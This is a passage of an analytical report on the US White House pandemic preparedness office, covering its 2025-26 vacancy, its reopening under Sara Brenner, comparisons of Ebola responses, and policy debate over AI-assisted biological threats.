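Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, made the harshest criticism, telling Science that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. The administration's stated aims contradict that claim about motive. Her practical objection is stronger. Scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. Under the policy, a scientist whose work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must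 stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. This is sensible when the surprise is obvious, but the penalties also apply to a failure to "recognize" that the work meets the definition, so a scientist who misreads an ambiguous result in good faith could face them too.

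## Outside assessments of the empty office and its reopening in 2026

After Parker resigned, critics argued that the White House had left the country more exposed to the next pandemic. Few of them set out the whole argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The law requires the White House to have OPPR.
2. From the middle of 2025, nobody worked there.
3. Federal agencies cannot settle their disagreements over an outbreak unless someone in the White House does it for them.
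4. The country was therefore less prepared.

The claims about the law and the empty office are well supported. The claim about agencies is plausible, though the evidence from past outbreaks is mixed, and the conclusion is very hard to test.

### The legal duty and the vacancy

James Lawler told Laub that Congress had directed that the office exist and that the Constitution obliges the president to carry out such laws. Romanik made the same complaint in Think Global Health, adding that the act had passed with bipartisan support. Senator Murray had objected on similar grounds in March 2025.

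The White House told NOTUS that three councils share the work. In its reported replies, it has not argued that the law is invalid. The councils may well do the work, but that doesn't answer the legal complaint, because Congress required an office with a director, not just that someone perform its functions. Congress also gave the director a seat on two of those councils, so both lacked that member while the post was empty. OPPR's next report to Congress on biological threats was due around the end of June 2026, when the office had no staff to write it.

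Hardly anyone disputes that the office was empty. The Washington Post's August 2026 account is slightly more careful than most. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of it, *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity. Some officials may still have handled the subject alongside other duties. The three councils presumably had such officials, but the White House has not said how many.

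### The case for a White House coordinator

Lawler argued to Laub for a White House office whose experts could broker between agencies and give the president a candid assessment, as the NSC does for other threats. NIH pays for basic research on drugs and vaccines, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prepares for new diseases at home and abroad, and the Pentagon runs its own research on biological threats. The State Department evacuates infected Americans from other countries. Homeland Security helps coordinate emergency responses, but the health department's preparedness arm has the legal lead in health emergencies. A former official told NOTUS that somebody has to "break the tie and say who's in charge."

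The head of the preparedness arm cannot give orders to the Pentagon or the State Department, which weakens the argument that the law already puts that arm in charge. The post also apparently had no confirmed holder in 2026. The White House announced Sean Kaufman as its nominee in April, according to *(More) Recent Shifts in HHS Leadership* (2026) from ASTHO, the association of state health officials. On 10 November, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, from the health research organisation KFF, still listed him as principal deputy.

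When Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018, nobody at the NSC was leading the American response, after Bolton's reorganisation that May. Departments and agencies mostly coordinated among themselves, according to KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), and the United States was still the largest donor. But they had the advantage of an available vaccine, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the administration dissolved in 2025, could lead the work.

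The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 gives the critics some support. The White House first asked an office in the health department to coordinate the response. In October, about seven months after the first confirmed cases, President Obama appointed an Ebola coordinator in the White House, which suggests that the earlier arrangement wasn't working. The appointment may also have been political. The Heritage Foundation's *If Ebola Returns, Is Washington Or WHO Any Better Prepared?* suggested that Obama mainly wanted to blunt criticism, and questioned what, "if anything," the coordinator had done.

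Yet during that same epidemic, The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, had made much the same complaint about Obama that Trump's critics made in 2025. It said he no longer had a biodefense directorate because he had lost it when he merged the Homeland Security Council's staff into the NSC's.

### Whether the country was less prepared

While OPPR was empty, the country had a record measles outbreak, and officials also had to deal with hantavirus on a cruise ship, Ebola in Congo and a parasite on lettuce that sickened thousands. NOTUS reports that public health experts called the administration's responses slow or inadequate, and all five former health officials it interviewed said the country risked being underprepared. There was plenty to coordinate, but the outbreaks don't show that a fully staffed office would have handled them better.

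KFF's comparison of three Ebola responses is the best available check, because it covers one outbreak that began while OPPR was empty.

| Outbreak | Early US funding | CDC emergency centre opened | White House coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa, 2014–2015 | $21 million in six months | 110 days after confirmed cases | Coordinator from October 2014 |
| Congo, 2018–2020 | $98 million in the first year | 10 months after confirmed cases | No NSC lead |
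| Congo, 2026 | $375 million pledged in two months | 2 days after confirmed cases | None at first; an NSC director from July |

KFF concluded that the government had responded about as fast in 2026 as in the earlier outbreaks, and with more money. This counts against any claim that the government could not respond without OPPR. But the figures measure effort rather than results, and they compare a pledge in 2026 with money that USAID reported providing in the earlier outbreaks. By 25 July the outbreak had caused 3,200 reported cases and 1,405 deaths. No vaccine is available for this species of Ebola, so the toll is weak evidence either way about American coordination. KFF also warned that the lack of clear coordination between departments could matter more if the outbreak lasted a long time.

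Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the empty office. The United States had left the World Health Organization, and the State Department bureaus that took over from USAID had lost staff. In *Biosecurity 2026*, a summary of a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) write that many experts see the country as "more vulnerable to biothreats than ever before." They list the loss of the White House's coordinating function alongside the withdrawal from the World Health Organization and falling public trust in public health.

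The late research rules are also weak evidence. Former officials told NOTUS that OPPR had helped get policy on biological threats finished under Biden, but the one who explained the delay blamed turnover at the NSC and OSTP. The main policy came out about four weeks after OPPR reopened, but given its length, it was probably close to finished by then.

Most of these critics also had some stake in the office. Romanik helped run it, Murray co-wrote the law that created it, and Bryon Cohen, the only former official NOTUS names, used to advise it. They know its work better than almost anyone, but they are also most likely to think it mattered. The anonymous officials are harder to judge. Two of the three who gave the Washington Post its staffing figures had worked for both Biden and Trump, according to the version of the story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, so party loyalty doesn't obviously explain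 what they said.

Lawler is one of the more persuasive critics, partly because he also blames Biden. He told Laub that Biden's administration had made a deliberate political decision to be done with pandemics. If he is right, a fully staffed OPPR did not guarantee that the White House took pandemics seriously.

### Parker's different emphasis

Parker's January 2026 article in the Washington Examiner focuses instead on the health department's preparedness arm, which he calls the "backbone of biodefense." He praises the administration for prioritizing it. He wants the government to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which provides the agency's legal and funding framework, and to treat the agency's stockpile as a national security asset. Much of his case concerns smallpox, which he fears Russia or another hostile state could use as a weapon.

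Parker calls for a comprehensive biodefense strategy but does not ask the White House to refill OPPR or his old directorate. He may think money and supplies matter more than coordination, or may have seen no point in publicly asking for staff that, according to unnamed officials, the White House had refused him. By law, the OPPR director's job includes leading this kind of strategy work, so Parker's programme may need the office even though he doesn't mention it.

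### The reopening

In the summer of 2026, the White House appointed Sara Brenner, a physician and former deputy head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to lead OPPR. It also brought Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, back to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Idowu does not seem to have taken over Parker's post, since he had been a senior director, which is normally a higher rank.

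Sources disagree on when OPPR reopened. The Jerusalem Post, following the Washington Post, puts it in the spring, after the Ebola outbreak began. NOTUS puts Brenner's appointment in early July, crediting a 1 July Bloomberg report. The later date is more likely, because in June ASTHO listed Brenner only as a counselor to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and a June version of KFF's tracker showed the OPPR post as vacant. The outbreak began in May, which may explain the spring date.

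Her formal position is less clear than the headlines suggested. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that she was "on detail from HHS," meaning on loan from the health department, to lead the office and help with several ongoing outbreaks. By law, the president appoints the director, and the spokesperson mentioned no such appointment. KFF lists her as director, but Parker's case shows that sources can easily give someone a job title based only on a press report.

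Brenner had relevant experience, having worked on data and testing in the federal COVID-19 response from 2020 to 2023, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). Her views on vaccines are a more awkward fit for an office that oversees vaccine development and supply. She wrote in a memo that there was no evidence COVID-19 vaccines benefit anyone under 18, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*. One former official told NOTUS that her selection showed the administration wanted someone it could trust.

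Former officials praised both women but said two people were too few. One said nobody could run OPPR "as an army of one," and Cohen said the two women deserved a full staff. The Atlantic Council was still urging Trump to restore White House capacity in September, two months after the appointments.

It is also unclear which plan officials were following. Romanik had warned in Think Global Health that in the next crisis the government would be rebuilding from scratch, without the playbooks it needed. The Biden-era playbook survived, and one of NOTUS's sources thought the administration had retrieved it but did not know how closely officials were following it. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) cites reporting that the administration had departed from earlier playbooks.

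On 16 July the group filed Freedom of Information Act requests with OPPR and the health department for the current plans, records of meetings OPPR had convened, and Brenner's messages about disease threats. It also asked for personnel records on her appointment, which could settle whether she was formally the director. The reopening made OPPR a more useful target for such requests because the NSC's records are shielded from disclosure.

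### Fear of AI-assisted attacks

The White House said it sent Brenner to OPPR at least partly because of Ebola. In August, The Washington Post described a wider effort to rebuild biological defenses, driven partly by fear that artificial intelligence could help people make deadly pathogens. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, OpenAI had held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. Politico had reported a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. At the Pentagon, a former official who led the first Trump administration's push for a COVID-19 vaccine was looking for ways to use AI against pandemics and biological warfare.

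The administration had earlier revoked a 2023 order on AI that called for stronger biological protections, and it had still not replaced the screening rules for made-to-order DNA. Former officials said it had also broken up units working on biological threats at Homeland Security and in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. A White House official responded that the administration's commitment on AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing" and that it had been developing policy for more than a year.

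Experts disagree about how much AI adds to the danger. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants at the Livermore workshop thought a usable biological weapon would probably remain too difficult for individuals or small apocalyptic groups, because they would also have to store, transport and deliver the agent. Participants also argued that most terrorist groups prefer attacks that are visible and easy to claim. But AI and biology, a "boutique issue" two years earlier, was central to the field by the time of the workshop, and participants in another session saw AI tools as raising the risk of accidental or deliberate outbreaks. The judgement about small groups dates from March 2026, and by August AI companies were reporting increasingly sophisticated biological capabilities in their models.

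None of this required OPPR. The reported initiative ran through the cybersecurity office and the health department, so the White House could take AI-related threats more seriously without giving Brenner more staff.

### Who leads OPPR in December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Kennedy announced that Brenner, who had led OPPR for about five months, would become acting commissioner of the FDA. Her predecessor's resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

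As of 5 December, the White House does not appear to have named a successor to Brenner. Neither CIDRAP nor ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions OPPR. She was the only official NOTUS had found at the office in July, so unless it has gained staff since then, it is probably empty again or close to it. Brenner could keep both jobs, though running the FDA is a full-time job. The White House could also have replaced her without an announcement, as it did not announce Parker's hiring either.

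Sara Brenner, the acting FDA commissioner, may not return soon. Acting agency heads can usually serve for about seven months, but some analysts expect the FDA to go without a permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.
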